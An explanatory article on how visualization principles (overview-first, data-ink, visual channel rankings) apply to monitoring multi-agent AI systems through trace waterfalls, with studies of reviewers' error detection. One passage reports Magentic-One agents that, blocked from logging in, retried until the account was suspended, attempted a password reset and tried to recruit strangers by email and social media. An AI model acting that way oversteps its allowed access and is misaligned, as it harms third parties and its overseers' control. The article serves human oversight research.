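# Information visualization principles applied to monitoring AI agent systems

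## What agent systems record, and what it means to oversee them

Information visualization is the practice of turning abstract data into pictures that people can search and compare by eye. Engineers use it to monitor software, now including AI agent systems, in which language models carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. Such a system leaves a long record of what it did, which someone has to read to notice that a task went wrong or to find out why. Readers usually rely on a timeline of the steps (a trace waterfall) or a diagram of the system's parts and the calls between them (an architecture map).

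Much of the general guidance on drawing such pictures comes from three people. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wrote a much-quoted rule that a display should offer an overview first and then detail. Edward Tufte, a political scientist and statistician, argued in *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information* (1983) for drawing data honestly and without clutter. Tamara Munzner, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, developed a method for matching a display to its data and to the reader's task. They did not devise this guidance for AI agents, and a picture that follows it might help people catch an agent's errors or might only make them faster and more confident.

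### A team of five

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, calling tools (a browser, say, or a file reader) and reacting to the results. Magentic-One, which Microsoft Research released in 2024, is a convenient example of several agents working together. The models inside it are long out of date, but researchers who study agent failures have kept returning to its logs. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe five members:

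- The orchestrator plans the task, assigns the work and decides when the job is done.
- The web surfer operates a browser. It turns each request into a single action, such as a click or a search, and reports back with a screenshot and a written description.
- The file surfer opens documents in a read-only viewer.
- The coder writes Python programs.
- The executor runs them. It contains no language model, so strictly speaking it is a tool, but the literature counts it as an agent.

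The orchestrator first lists the facts it has, the facts the team must look up or work out, and some educated guesses. From these it writes a plan in ordinary language, which no agent has to follow exactly. At every turn, it then answers five questions: whether the team has satisfied the request, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should get. Once it has counted more than two stalls, it stops to consider what went wrong, rewrites the plan, and clears the other agents' working memory. The plan at the top of the record may therefore not be the one the team was following at the end.

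A run is one execution of the system, from request to final answer. Its recorded steps, called spans, make up its trace. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, part of the documentation for an open standard for recording what software does, gives each span a name, an identifier, a start time, an end time and the identifier of its parent, the span that called it. The root span has no parent and covers the whole operation. Since every other span points to its parent, a program can rebuild the run as a tree, and a waterfall chart shows that tree against time. In a Magentic-One run, the root would be the whole task. The orchestrator's call to the web surfer would sit below it, and the model call in which the web surfer chose where to click would sit below that, followed by the click.

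OpenSearch's *Agent Traces*, the manual for an open-source trace viewer, lists other details that agent spans usually carry: the names of the agent, model and tool, the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the input and output messages. Readers need the messages most, but these may be missing. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which still have the status "Development", recording the chat history and the system's instructions is opt-in, so a trace can include the timing of every step without any of the messages.

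The status field is easy to misread too. A span has the status "Error" when the operation itself fails, for instance because a server returns an error code. A web search that runs without error but returns the wrong baseball player's statistics counts as a success.

### Two failed runs

The wrong-player example is a real case from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025). Epperson, Fourney and colleagues gave developers two runs in which the Magentic-One team of agents had failed. Both tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. One asked how many at bats the Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 regular season had that season (correct answer 519). The other asked which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east (correct answer Honolulu and Braintree, Massachusetts). The agents answered both questions incorrectly.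 The first run's log contained 71 messages and 6,368 words, and the second's contained 90 messages and 7,230 words.

At 240 words a minute, one log takes 27 minutes to read and the other takes 30. Participants in the first part of the study had 15 minutes per task and spent about ten minutes on average reading before they tried changing anything.

Apart from its length, a run can be hard to review because several things go wrong in it, and any of them could be called the main error. In the baseball run, the web surfer reached the right page but misread the table. The orchestrator's instructions had been too general and had left out the step of sorting the table first. The agents also tended to fall back on a famous player from the same team. The six participants' descriptions yielded four main errors for this run and three for the other.

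Zhang, Yin and colleagues met the same difficulty on a larger scale in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, including Magentic-One, and asked three experts to name the agent and the step responsible for each. An expert had to visit the websites in a browsing agent's history to tell whether the agent had overlooked something or the information wasn't there. The work took 84 hours, a little under half an hour per failure, and the experts still marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain. In *TRAIL* (2025), a similar project, annotating one trace took 30 to 40 minutes, or close to two hours including the rounds of checking.

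Other traces are much shorter or longer than these. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) reports a median of 14 events for customer-service dialogues and 35 for coding tasks, with a maximum of 250. (An event is not quite the same unit as a message, so the comparison is rough.) Fourney and colleagues called reading their own logs "slow and laborious" and had a language model condense them instead. Still, research on agent failures relies increasingly on inspecting and annotating traces by hand, according to *Annotrace* (2026).

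### Debugging and oversight

The participants in Epperson and colleagues' study knew that the run had failed and had the right answer in front of them, an advantage that many readers of agent records lack. Their task was debugging, a developer's search for the cause of a known failure. Oversight means noticing that an agent has gone wrong without being told, and acting on it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. It treats monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to justify intervening. This makes monitoring different from debugging, even when both use the same log. A developer who knows there is a fault keeps looking until they find it, but an overseer who finds no fault can't tell whether they missed one. If most runs are sound, an overseer who reports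 no fault will usually be right, and so has little incentive to look closely.

During the development of Magentic-One, a configuration mistake kept the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset the password. In a handful of other cases, they tried to recruit people to help them by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors or, once, drafting a freedom of information request. Fourney and colleagues report that these attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because human observers stopped them. A reviewer who saw only a correct final answer would not have known about any of this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors, so people have to follow the process, but the intermediate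 steps arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. It is a position paper, and it leaves to experiment how far a better display could help people keep up.

The timing of oversight also matters. Someone who reviews a finished run has the whole record and time to study it, but cannot undo actions such as sending an email. Someone who watches during the run can still stop it, but has only part of the record and often cannot yet tell whether a strange step is harmless. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who talked mostly about reviewing runs afterwards and rarely watched their agents live. They also did a good deal of work before a run, such as setting limits and agreeing on a plan with the agent. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company, and the interviewers suspect that live watching was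 rare because these developers gave their agents small, quick tasks. If so, rarely watching live may not suit agents that work for hours.

Three kinds of reader recur in this literature. The developer builds or maintains the system, can change its prompts and code, and wants to find the cause of a failure. The end user asked for the work and wants to know whether to accept the result, usually without knowing much about how the system is built. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people in this position, who had to judge whether an agent's finished answer was correct. The supervisor watches many agents, perhaps on behalf of other people, and has to decide which run to open before reading any of them. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) likewise distinguishes the people assigned to oversight from the system's users and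 developers. In practice, the roles overlap. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a user whom the agent repeatedly asks for approval is also doing an overseer's job.

### What to measure

Error detection means judging correctly whether a run or an answer contains an error. Error localization means naming the step or component where the error arose, which requires a rule about which mistake counts. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake in a failed run decisive if the run would have succeeded had that step been correct and the later steps followed correctly from it. If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts.

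Researchers then score localization in two ways. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines step accuracy as the probability of picking exactly the right step, and agent accuracy as the probability that the chosen step belongs to the right agent. In the baseball run, a blind guess would name the right agent one time in five but the right message only one time in 71. Both scores assume that the run failed, so they measure skill at debugging, and someone who does well on them could still approve faulty runs.

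Time is simple to record. Readers rate their own confidence, and the rating means little until it is compared with whether they were right; high confidence in a wrong judgement is false confidence. An intervention succeeds if it puts the run back on course, which is hard to do. In the second part of the study by Epperson and colleagues, eight participants received a list of the errors that earlier readers had found, and only two steered the agents to the right answer. One measure can also improve without the others. In the last experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a new display helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident than before.

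Detection itself needs two numbers:

hit rate = faulty runs flagged ÷ all faulty runs

false-alarm rate = sound runs flagged ÷ all sound runs

Suppose that 10 of 100 runs are faulty, and a reviewer catches 6 of them but wrongly flags 9 of the 90 sound ones. The hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. The reviewer was right about 6 faulty runs and 81 sound ones, so accuracy is 87%, which is lower than the 90% they would get by approving every run without reading it.

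| | Faults caught (of 10) | Sound runs flagged (of 90) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 6 | 9 | 60% | 10% | 87% |
| More suspicious reviewer | 9 | 36 | 90% | 40% | 63% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of oversight. A reviewer scores higher than blanket approval only by catching more faults than they raise false alarms, because accuracy treats a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad, which they seldom are. If a missed fault is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer's mistakes add up to 4*k* + 9 and those of blanket approval to 10*k*, so the reviewer does better when *k* exceeds 1.5.

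Both reviewers in the table are about equally good at telling faulty runs from sound ones. Signal detection theory measures this ability as sensitivity, *d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Both have a *d′* of about 1.53. They differ in their criterion, the amount of evidence they want before they object. The more suspicious reviewer is the better choice when a missed fault is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

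Changing what reviewers see can shift their criterion without affecting their sensitivity. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Accuracy*, but their reviewers were language models, so the result is not evidence about people. They kept the answers and evidence the same and lengthened the account of how each answer was reached. The models still caught nearly every planted error, but the most susceptible model rejected 96% of correct answers, up from 58%.

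Studies define a hit differently, so comparing their hit rates requires checking the definitions. Chen and colleagues count a hit when the reviewer rejects an error, as in the table. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts a hit when the person accepts correct AI advice and a false alarm when the person accepts incorrect advice, so someone who approves everything has a hit rate of 100%.

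## What Shneiderman, Tufte and Munzner advise, and how well it is tested

Shneiderman based his advice on software projects he had worked on, Tufte on two centuries of published charts, and Munzner partly on laboratory experiments testing how accurately people compare lengths, angles and areas. None of the three was considering hit rates or false alarms. Researchers who later tested the advice mostly timed people or asked them to read off values, so there is better evidence on whether a display is quick to read than on whether it helps people notice mistakes.

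### Overview first

In *The Eyes Have It*, Shneiderman (1996) summarized his advice in one line: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." He called it the Visual Information Seeking Mantra and printed it ten times in a row, once for each project in which he had rediscovered it. He drew it from experience and described it as only a starting point.

The rest of the paper sorts displays by task and by type of data. The mantra covers the first four of seven tasks:

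- Overview: see the entire collection.
- Zoom: move in on the items of interest.
- Filter: remove the uninteresting ones.
- Details-on-demand: select an item or a group and get its details.
- Relate: see how items are connected.
- History: keep a record of the user's own actions, so that the user can undo, replay or refine them.
- Extract: save a subset of the items, along with the query that produced it.

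Some of the advice includes specific numbers. One design shows an overview with a movable box and magnifies the area inside the box in a second panel. This works for magnifications of about 3 to 30 times. A filter should update the screen within 100 milliseconds. Details should be easy to browse once filtering has cut the collection to a few dozen items.

The seven data types are one-dimensional (text, program code, lists), two-dimensional (maps, floor plans), three-dimensional (molecules, buildings), temporal, multi-dimensional (records with many attributes), tree and network. People ask different questions about each. Temporal items have a start and a finish and can overlap, so people ask what happened before, after or during something else. In a tree, people ask how many levels there are or how many children an item has. In a network, any item can link to any other, and people look for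 paths. A trace combines several of these types. Its messages are text, its spans are temporal and form a tree, and the calls between components form a network.

Designers have treated Shneiderman's mantra as a rule, though he offered it as a starting point. In *Beyond Guidelines*, Craft and Cairns reviewed 52 works that cited his paper, 34 of which described new visualization systems. The designers of most of these systems used the mantra to justify their designs, but they rarely explained why they had chosen it, and many did not specify how they had applied it. Craft and Cairns found no study that had validated the mantra. One evaluation used the seven tasks as a checklist to grade three displays of hierarchies, but a display can meet such a checklist without helping its users. These criticisms apply more to Shneiderman's readers than to Shneiderman, who had called his ideas descriptive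 and explanatory. Craft and Cairns also acknowledge that people have built useful systems by following his ideas.

Part of the difficulty is that "overview" has two meanings. Hornbæk and Hertzum (2011) separate overviewing, which a person does, from an overview, which is a component on a screen. They point out that Shneiderman starts with the activity, but his examples are all components. A panel labelled "Overview" may not give anyone an overview, and someone can get one without such a panel by skimming the headings of a text file.

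Experimenters have mostly tested the component. Cockburn, Karlson and Bederson (2008), in *A Review of Overview+Detail, Zooming, and Focus+Context Interfaces*, compared three ways of combining the whole with its parts. Overview-plus-detail displays put both on the screen, in separate panels. Zooming displays show them one after the other. Focus-plus-context displays, such as a fisheye view, enlarge the part of interest inside a compressed picture of the rest. Five of the experiments they review show how mixed the results are:

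| What people did | What the overview display competed with | Result for the overview |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts from medical histories drawn as timelines | Zooming only | Faster |
| Read scientific documents | Plain text and fisheye text | Slowest reading, best comprehension, preferred |
| Navigated a map whose labels adapted to the zoom level | The same map without an overview | Slower, but preferred |
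| Browsed a large tree | The same displays without an overview | No change in speed, but more enjoyable |
| Drove in a simulator | One large screen with a sharp centre | Worse performance |

The medical timelines are the most similar of these to a trace, and the results support Shneiderman's advice, though he was one of the two experimenters. The driving simulator is the most similar to watching an agent live. Cockburn and colleagues attribute the bad result there to split attention, since the driver had to keep switching between views.

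Two of these experiments suggest that a display can make people faster or happier without making them more accurate. In the reading experiment, the fisheye view worked much like a condensed agent log. It kept the headings and the first and last paragraphs of each section at normal size and shrank everything else until the reader clicked on it. People read fastest with this view but understood least. In the map experiment, people preferred the overview, although it slowed them down and they remembered the map's layout less well. A developer's preference for a trace viewer is therefore weak evidence that the viewer works.

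In one experiment, people found and repaired broken connections in diagrams of a hierarchical network faster with a fisheye view than with a zooming one. But only the fisheye view could enlarge more than one place at once, so it is unclear whether the fisheye itself helped or whether seeing two places together did. Cockburn and colleagues conclude in their 2008 review that the best technique depends on the task and that the research does not yield clear guidelines. Screens have improved since then, but the effort of switching attention between panels probably hasn't changed much.

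### Search first

Some people don't need an overview. A fraud analyst may want to know what is connected to one suspicious bank account, and a programmer may want to know what depends on one piece of code. For such users, van Ham and Perer's *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand* proposes the order in its title. The user searches a network for a node to focus on. The program then works out which other nodes are most relevant, draws only those, and adds more when the user clicks.

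The program ranks each node by its degree of interest, an idea that George Furnas introduced for trees in 1986:

DOI(*x* | *y*, *z*) = API(*x*) + UI(*x*, *z*) + D(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is the node the program is scoring, *y* is the focus and *z* is the user's search. API, or a priori interest, is the node's importance regardless of what the user wants, and one possible measure is its number of links. UI is how well the node matches the search. D depends on the node's distance from the focus, with nearer nodes counting for more. Starting at the focus, the program repeatedly adds the highest-scoring neighbour of the nodes it already has, until it reaches a size limit.

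A simple version of this can miss a very relevant node if all its neighbours have low scores, because the program never chooses those neighbours. Van Ham and Perer solve this by also giving each node a fraction of its highest-scoring neighbour's score. If the fraction is one half and a node scores 8, a neighbour with a score of 0 rises to 4 and the next node along rises to 2. The program can then follow the rising scores to the relevant node.

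They demonstrated the system on a network of more than 300,000 US court cases with 3.3 million citations between them. This shows that the method can handle a very large network, but not that it helps lawyers reach better conclusions. The rival slogan therefore has no stronger experimental support than the mantra.

The two also conflict less than they seem to, because the choice between them depends on whether the reader already knows what to look for. Shneiderman himself wrote that a foreigner who knows the name of New Orleans but not its location may do better with an alphabetical list than with a map.

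### Ink and honesty

Tufte, in *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information*, put much of his advice into two ratios. The first is about clutter:

data-ink ratio = ink that shows data ÷ all the ink in the graphic

Data-ink is the ink a designer cannot erase without losing information. One of Tufte's examples is a textbook chart of the atomic volumes of the chemical elements, in which 63 small grid marks distract from 76 data points. The chart's data-ink ratio, the share of its ink that is data-ink, is below 0.6. Erasing the grid marks and part of the frame raises the ratio to about 0.9 and makes it easier to see that several elements do not fit the smooth curves very well.

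Designers should usually remove redundant ink as well. A shaded bar with a number on top shows its value in six ways: the heights of its left edge, right edge and shading, the positions of its top line and number, and the number itself. A designer could remove any five of these and the sixth would still show the value.

People often quote Tufte's rule about the data-ink ratio without his qualifications. He says to maximize the ratio "within reason", and he estimates that the rule gives sensible advice for perhaps two-thirds of statistical graphics and that the ratio is ill-defined or inappropriate for the rest. He also kept the reference curves in a chart of the chemical elements, because the dots lost their structure without them.

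The second ratio is about exaggeration:

lie factor = size of the effect shown in the graphic ÷ size of the effect in the data

In 1978 the *New York Times* drew the fuel economy standards for American cars as lines across a road. The standard was to rise from 18 to 27.5 miles per gallon, an increase of 53%. The line for 18 was 0.6 inches long and the line for 27.5 was 5.3 inches, an increase of 783%. Tufte's lie factor is the change shown in the graphic divided by the change in the data, which here is 783 ÷ 53, or 14.8. He counts anything above 1.05 or below 0.95 as substantial distortion.

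The lie factor depends on what the viewer compares. One magazine drew the price of oil as a row of growing barrels. The price had risen by 454%, and the lie factor is 9.4 if the viewer compares the areas of the drawings but 59.4 if the viewer imagines the barrels' volumes.

Tufte knew that people misjudge sizes even when the drawing is accurate. He cites experiments in which the perceived area of a circle was roughly the true area raised to the power 0.8, give or take 0.3. At 0.8, a circle with four times the area looks about three times as large. At 0.5 it looks twice as large, and at 1.1 it looks about 4.6 times as large. Tufte called this discouraging and chose to measure sizes as drawn rather than as perceived, which is reasonable because a designer can hardly draw a different chart for every viewer. But viewers may still misread a chart with a lie factor of 1, which only means that the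 sizes drawn are proportional to the data.

Tufte's other recommendations are about fitting in more data. He defines data density as the number of entries in the data table divided by the area of the graphic, and he wants it high (again "within reason"). One way to achieve this is with small multiples, which are small charts that share a design but show different slices of the data. His example has twelve maps of air pollution over southern California, for three pollutants at four times of day, with 2,400 locations on each map. A viewer who has learned to read one map can read them all, and any difference between them reflects a difference in pollution.

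Tufte (2004), in *Sparkline theory and practice*, defines a sparkline as a "small intense, simple, word-sized graphic" that can sit inside a sentence or a table. It has no frame or tick marks, so its data-ink ratio is 1.0 (Tufte, 2016, *Sparklines History by Tufte*). Because it has no scale, a sparkline shows the shape of the data well but makes values hard to read.

Tufte argues mainly by example, redrawing charts so that readers can see the improvement. In an experiment reported in *Useful Junk?* (2010), Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues compared heavily decorated charts by the illustrator Nigel Holmes with plain versions they had made. They asked 20 people to describe what the charts showed. People were no less accurate with the decorated charts, and after two to three weeks they remembered those charts better than the plain ones.

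This counts against the view that decoration always gets in the way. It is less relevant to someone who has to check a run now and doesn't need to remember it later. The charts also contained only a few numbers each. *An Empirical Study on Using Visual Embellishments in Visualization* (Borgo and colleagues, 2012) found that decoration helped memory too, but that it slowed visual search, which is much closer to what someone monitoring agents does.

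### The *Challenger* charts

Tufte also made the best-known claim that a better chart could have prevented a disaster. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, and they faxed 13 charts to support their case. NASA officials challenged the argument, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

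In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Tufte blamed the charts for the decision to launch *Challenger*. They showed O-ring damage and temperatures, but none plotted damage against temperature for all the earlier flights. Tufte drew that plot, and it showed O-ring damage on every launch below 66°F. The forecast for the *Challenger* launch was 26 to 29°F, far below the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F. He argued that nobody who had seen such a chart would have dared to launch.

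Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). Roger Boisjoly was one of the engineers who had argued against the launch. They argue that Tufte misunderstood both the engineers' argument and their evidence. The engineers did not have all the temperatures he plotted. His horizontal axis mixed O-ring temperatures from earlier flights with the forecast air temperature. His vertical axis showed an index of general damage, but the engineers were worried about hot gas blowing past the seals.

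The reply is persuasive about the chart and about who deserves the blame, but it leaves open whether a different chart would have changed the decision, and there is no way to test that. Tufte drew his plot eleven years later, when everyone knew that temperature was the variable to show, whereas the engineers had to choose it beforehand. They did identify the danger, but they lacked the authority to stop the launch. The dispute is a case report about persuasion under pressure and poor evidence that displays help people detect faults.

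### What, why and how

Munzner built on the perception experiments that Tufte had looked at and set aside. In her textbook *Visualization Analysis and Design* (2014), she asks three questions about any display: what data it shows, why someone is looking at it, and how it draws the data and lets the person interact with them.

The "why" needs an action and a target, such as "compare two runs" or "find the step with the longest delay". A developer looking for the slowest step in a trace and an overseer looking in the same trace for a step where the agent misread a web page have the same "what" but different "whys". Under Munzner's method, the designer would settle that difference before drawing anything.

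For the "how", Munzner adopts two principles that Jock Mackinlay set out in the 1980s for software that designs charts automatically. Both concern visual channels, the visible properties that represent data, such as position, length or colour.

Expressiveness means that a display should show all the information in the data and nothing else. Colouring five agents from pale to dark blue breaks this principle, because the shades suggest an order the agents do not have. Effectiveness means that the most important attributes should get the visual channels people read best.

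Munzner ranks the channels accordingly. For quantities and other ordered data, position along a common scale comes first, followed by position on unaligned scales, length, angle, area, depth, colour lightness and saturation, then curvature and volume. For categories, the order is region of space, hue, motion and shape.

Much of the ranking for quantities goes back to *Graphical Perception* (1984), in which the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill asked people what percentage the smaller of two marked parts of a chart was of the larger. People were most accurate when they compared positions along a common scale. Their errors were about twice as large when they compared the angles of a pie chart. In *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception* (2010), Heer and Bostock repeated the experiment with online workers and got a similar ranking.

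The ranking of visual channels holds up less well when the task changes. In *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels* (2021), McColeman and colleagues briefly showed people two, four or eight values and asked them to reproduce the values from memory. The old ranking did not hold even for two values, and the ranking found in this task changed with the number of marks. The number of marks had a far larger effect than the choice of channel.

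The ranking is a good guide to how precisely someone can compare two bars, but its use for traces is seriously limited. Few people who read a trace want to know what percentage one span is of another. They scan dozens of marks for one that looks wrong, and the experiments behind the ranking did not test that task.

### Four levels, four kinds of mistake

Munzner's most useful contribution to the question of evidence is an earlier paper, *A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation* (2009). It divides design into four levels. The decisions at each level become the starting point for the next, so a mistake near the top spoils everything below it, however good the later work is. In the summary by Parsons, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Situatedness in Visualization Design*, the four threats are the wrong problem, the wrong abstraction, the wrong encoding and the wrong algorithm.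 Each needs a different test:

| Level | What can go wrong | A fitting test |
|---|---|---|
| Domain problem | The intended users do not have this problem | Interview and observe them first; see later whether they adopt the tool |
| Data and task abstraction | The display shows the wrong thing | Study people using the tool for their own work |
| Encoding and interaction | The way of showing it does not work | Justify the design from known principles; measure time and errors in a laboratory |
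| Algorithm | The program is too slow or uses too much memory | Analyse its complexity; measure its speed and memory use |

The model is useful because researchers often test one level and draw conclusions about another. For example, fast code does not show that people can read the picture, and a laboratory experiment in which people quickly find the longest bar does not show that they needed to find it. For agent systems, debugging and oversight differ at the second level, so a good result for one does not carry over to the other.

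Meulemans (2026), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Information Visualization*, objects that the model gives algorithms too little weight. Its bottom level mainly covers whether the program is efficient and, briefly, whether it draws the kind of picture the designer specified. But the specification "nodes joined by links" leaves open where each node goes and which way each link runs. The algorithm determines both, and this affects what people see. Two programs can follow the same specification for the same agent system, and one can produce a tidy hub while the other produces a tangle.

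As a result, according to Meulemans, designers adopt rules of thumb that look good on a few examples, without defining what a good layout is. And when a display performs badly, researchers may reject the whole type of display when the fault lay in the layout. He proposes an extra step, the "metric idiom", between encoding and algorithm. The designer breaks quality down into aspects, such as whether each symbol is visible and whether the layout reflects the structure of the data, then turns each into either a hard constraint ("no two nodes overlap") or a measure to optimize ("as few crossing links as possible"). Anyone can then score any layout, including one drawn by hand.

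He supports this with reasoning and worked examples rather than an experiment, but the argument is sound, and it matters for architecture maps. If a map does no better than a raw log in an experiment, that isn't evidence against maps in general unless the researchers show that the layout was good. The argument applies less to trace waterfalls, where start and end times largely determine each bar's position.

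Parsons and colleagues conclude that frameworks such as Munzner's help once someone can pose a recognizable question, and help less before that. They gave eleven expert designers an open-ended challenge to complete in about 90 minutes, had them keep diaries on their own projects for up to eight weeks, and then interviewed them. The designers often had to act before they knew what the problem was, so they tried out a partial picture to learn which questions the data could answer. The study describes how experts work, but it did not compare the quality of designs made with and without a framework, so it cannot show which approach works better.

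### Predictions for agent traces

In the baseball run from the previous section, the web surfer misread a table and reported the wrong player's statistics. A developer who knows the answer should have been 519 at bats can search the trace for the number the agents gave instead, open the step where it first appears, and work outwards from there. This follows van Ham and Perer's order. An overseer who doesn't know that anything is wrong has nothing to search for and needs another way to start. Shneiderman's advice should therefore matter more for oversight than for debugging.

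An overview of a trace is also likely to be weakest for oversight, because it can show only what fits into a small mark, typically the agent, start, end and status. The step that fetched the wrong statistics ran normally and counted as a success, so its mark looks like those around it. Cockburn and colleagues review several experiments on a tree browser that compresses the outer branches. The browser did well when the visible labels gave strong clues about what lay further out and badly when the clues were weak. By analogy, an overview should help people find crashes, stalls and loops, which have a visible shape, but do little to help them find a plausible step with the wrong content.

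Zooming and filtering have a similar problem. They reduce the number of items, but the baseball log has only 71 messages, not far above the few dozen that Shneiderman considered easy to browse. The log is long because its messages average 90 words each, and the reader still has to read the ones that remain after filtering.

Tufte and Shneiderman disagree about how much to hide. Shneiderman would keep the messages hidden until someone clicks. Tufte distrusts displays that show little, because people cannot tell what the designer has left out. He wants as much as possible visible at once so that people can compare it. On his advice, a trace viewer should print at least part of every message next to its bar. If the decisive evidence is in the messages, people should catch more errors with Tufte's design but take longer to read it. The reading experiment gives this some support, since the fisheye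 view was quick to read but comprehension suffered.

Tufte's and Munzner's principles can lead to different judgments about the use of length. A trace waterfall that draws each span in exact proportion to its duration has a lie factor of 1, so it satisfies Tufte's rule. Under Munzner's effectiveness principle, the choice also depends on whether duration matters enough to the task to be shown with the most effective visual channels. It does when someone is looking for delays, but not when they are looking for a misread table, and the display will draw attention to slow steps whether or not they are wrong.

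Drawing steps exactly in proportion to their duration can also make short ones invisible. If a ten-minute run fills 1,000 pixels, a one-minute span takes up 100 pixels and a 30-millisecond tool call takes up a twentieth of a pixel. A designer might draw the tool call 2 pixels wide so that people can see it and click on it. The span then looks 50 times as long as the call, although it lasted 2,000 times as long. The lie factor is about 0.02, which is a substantial distortion by Tufte's standard, but the distortion is worth accepting if the tool call sent an unauthorized email.

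Redundancy causes a smaller disagreement. A failed span that is red, carries a warning icon and has the word "Error" beside it shows the same fact three times, and a strict reading of Tufte would erase two of them. Munzner's principles leave room for all three if failure is what the reader most needs to see. (Tufte does allow redundancy that has "a distinctly worthy purpose", so a designer could defend the icon to him.)

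Tufte's advice is the most promising for a supervisor choosing which of many runs to open. Small multiples or a column of sparklines would show each run in the same design, so a run that took an unusual path should stand out. This should work for rare faults, but if every run has the same fault, all the pictures will look alike and the supervisor will have no reason to open any of them.

The three say much less about confidence. Shneiderman's tasks and Munzner's channel rankings concern what people can find and how accurately they can read it, not how sure they feel afterwards. Tufte praises data-rich designs for lending credibility to evidence, but in an agent trace they could also lend credibility to a run that went wrong. A reader who sees a dense, accurate picture of 71 steps may believe the run is under control, even though the picture doesn't show whether the web surfer read the right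 row.

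## Trace waterfalls

A trace waterfall shows each span of a run as a horizontal bar on a shared time axis, beneath the span that called it. Many tracing tools draw their data this way, according to OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*. Engineers developed the chart to find why web services were slow. Agent viewers use it almost unchanged, and it still shows delays much better than mistakes.

### From slow searches to agents

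*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) explains that a single Google web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team. An engineer could see that a search had taken too long but not which service was at fault, and even the best engineers routinely guessed wrong. Dapper recorded each search as a tree of spans with parent links, the structure that OpenTelemetry still uses, and gave all the spans of one search a shared trace identifier. Its viewer showed the levels of the tree as nested coloured rectangles below a timeline, and the user could open and close branches. Within each call, green marked the time spent in the server and blue the time spent on the network.

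About 200 Google engineers used the viewer on a typical weekday. One advertising team estimated that Dapper's data had helped it cut its response times by a factor of about 100, though there was no comparison group. The team also found that its software was mistakenly querying the master copy of a database when a read-only copy would have worked and used fewer resources. A trace can expose this kind of mistake because calling the wrong component changes the tree.

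Other companies built tracing systems after Dapper. Twitter released its own, Zipkin, as open source in 2012, and Aniszczyk (2012) thanked the Dapper team in *Distributed Systems Tracing with Zipkin*. Uber's engineers looked into Zipkin before they built Jaeger, which was recording thousands of traces a second by the start of 2017, according to Uber (2017).

Dapper saved effort in two ways that work well for finding delays but poorly for oversight. The first was sampling. Its first production version kept about one trace in 1,024, since its designers reasoned that any notable pattern in a busy service would appear thousands of times. That is true of a slow database, but an agent may send an unauthorized email only once. If three runs in a day go wrong like this, sampling at that rate has about a 0.3% chance of capturing any of them.

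Sigelman and colleagues point out that services with less traffic can keep every trace, and many agent systems have little traffic by Google's standards. For systems that sample traces, OpenTelemetry lists the details that should be available to the sampler when a span begins: the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. These details don't show whether the step is about to go wrong.

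Dapper also recorded the names of calls but not their contents, to protect private data. Agent frameworks vary in whether they follow this practice by default. Cloudflare's *Tracing* describes Think, which stores messages only if the developer opts in, and Flue, which stores them unless the developer opts out. Clicking on the same bar could therefore show a full conversation or no messages, depending on the framework and its settings.

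### The conventions for agents

Waterfall viewers can draw agents' work because OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI set standard names and details for the spans. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) describes how a working group formed in April 2024 to standardize records of single model calls, and how later versions added agents, tools and workflows. An agent's turn is now a span called "invoke_agent", with its model calls ("chat") and tool calls ("execute_tool") beneath it. Since version 1.41, the name of a tool call's span has to include the tool, so a reader can tell a search ("execute_tool web_search") from a calculation without clicking.

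The conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). On 4 December everything in it still had the status "Development", and *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) warned developers that names could change. Even so, Anthropic began a public beta in October that sends traces from its Claude Platform to developers' existing monitoring tools, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026).

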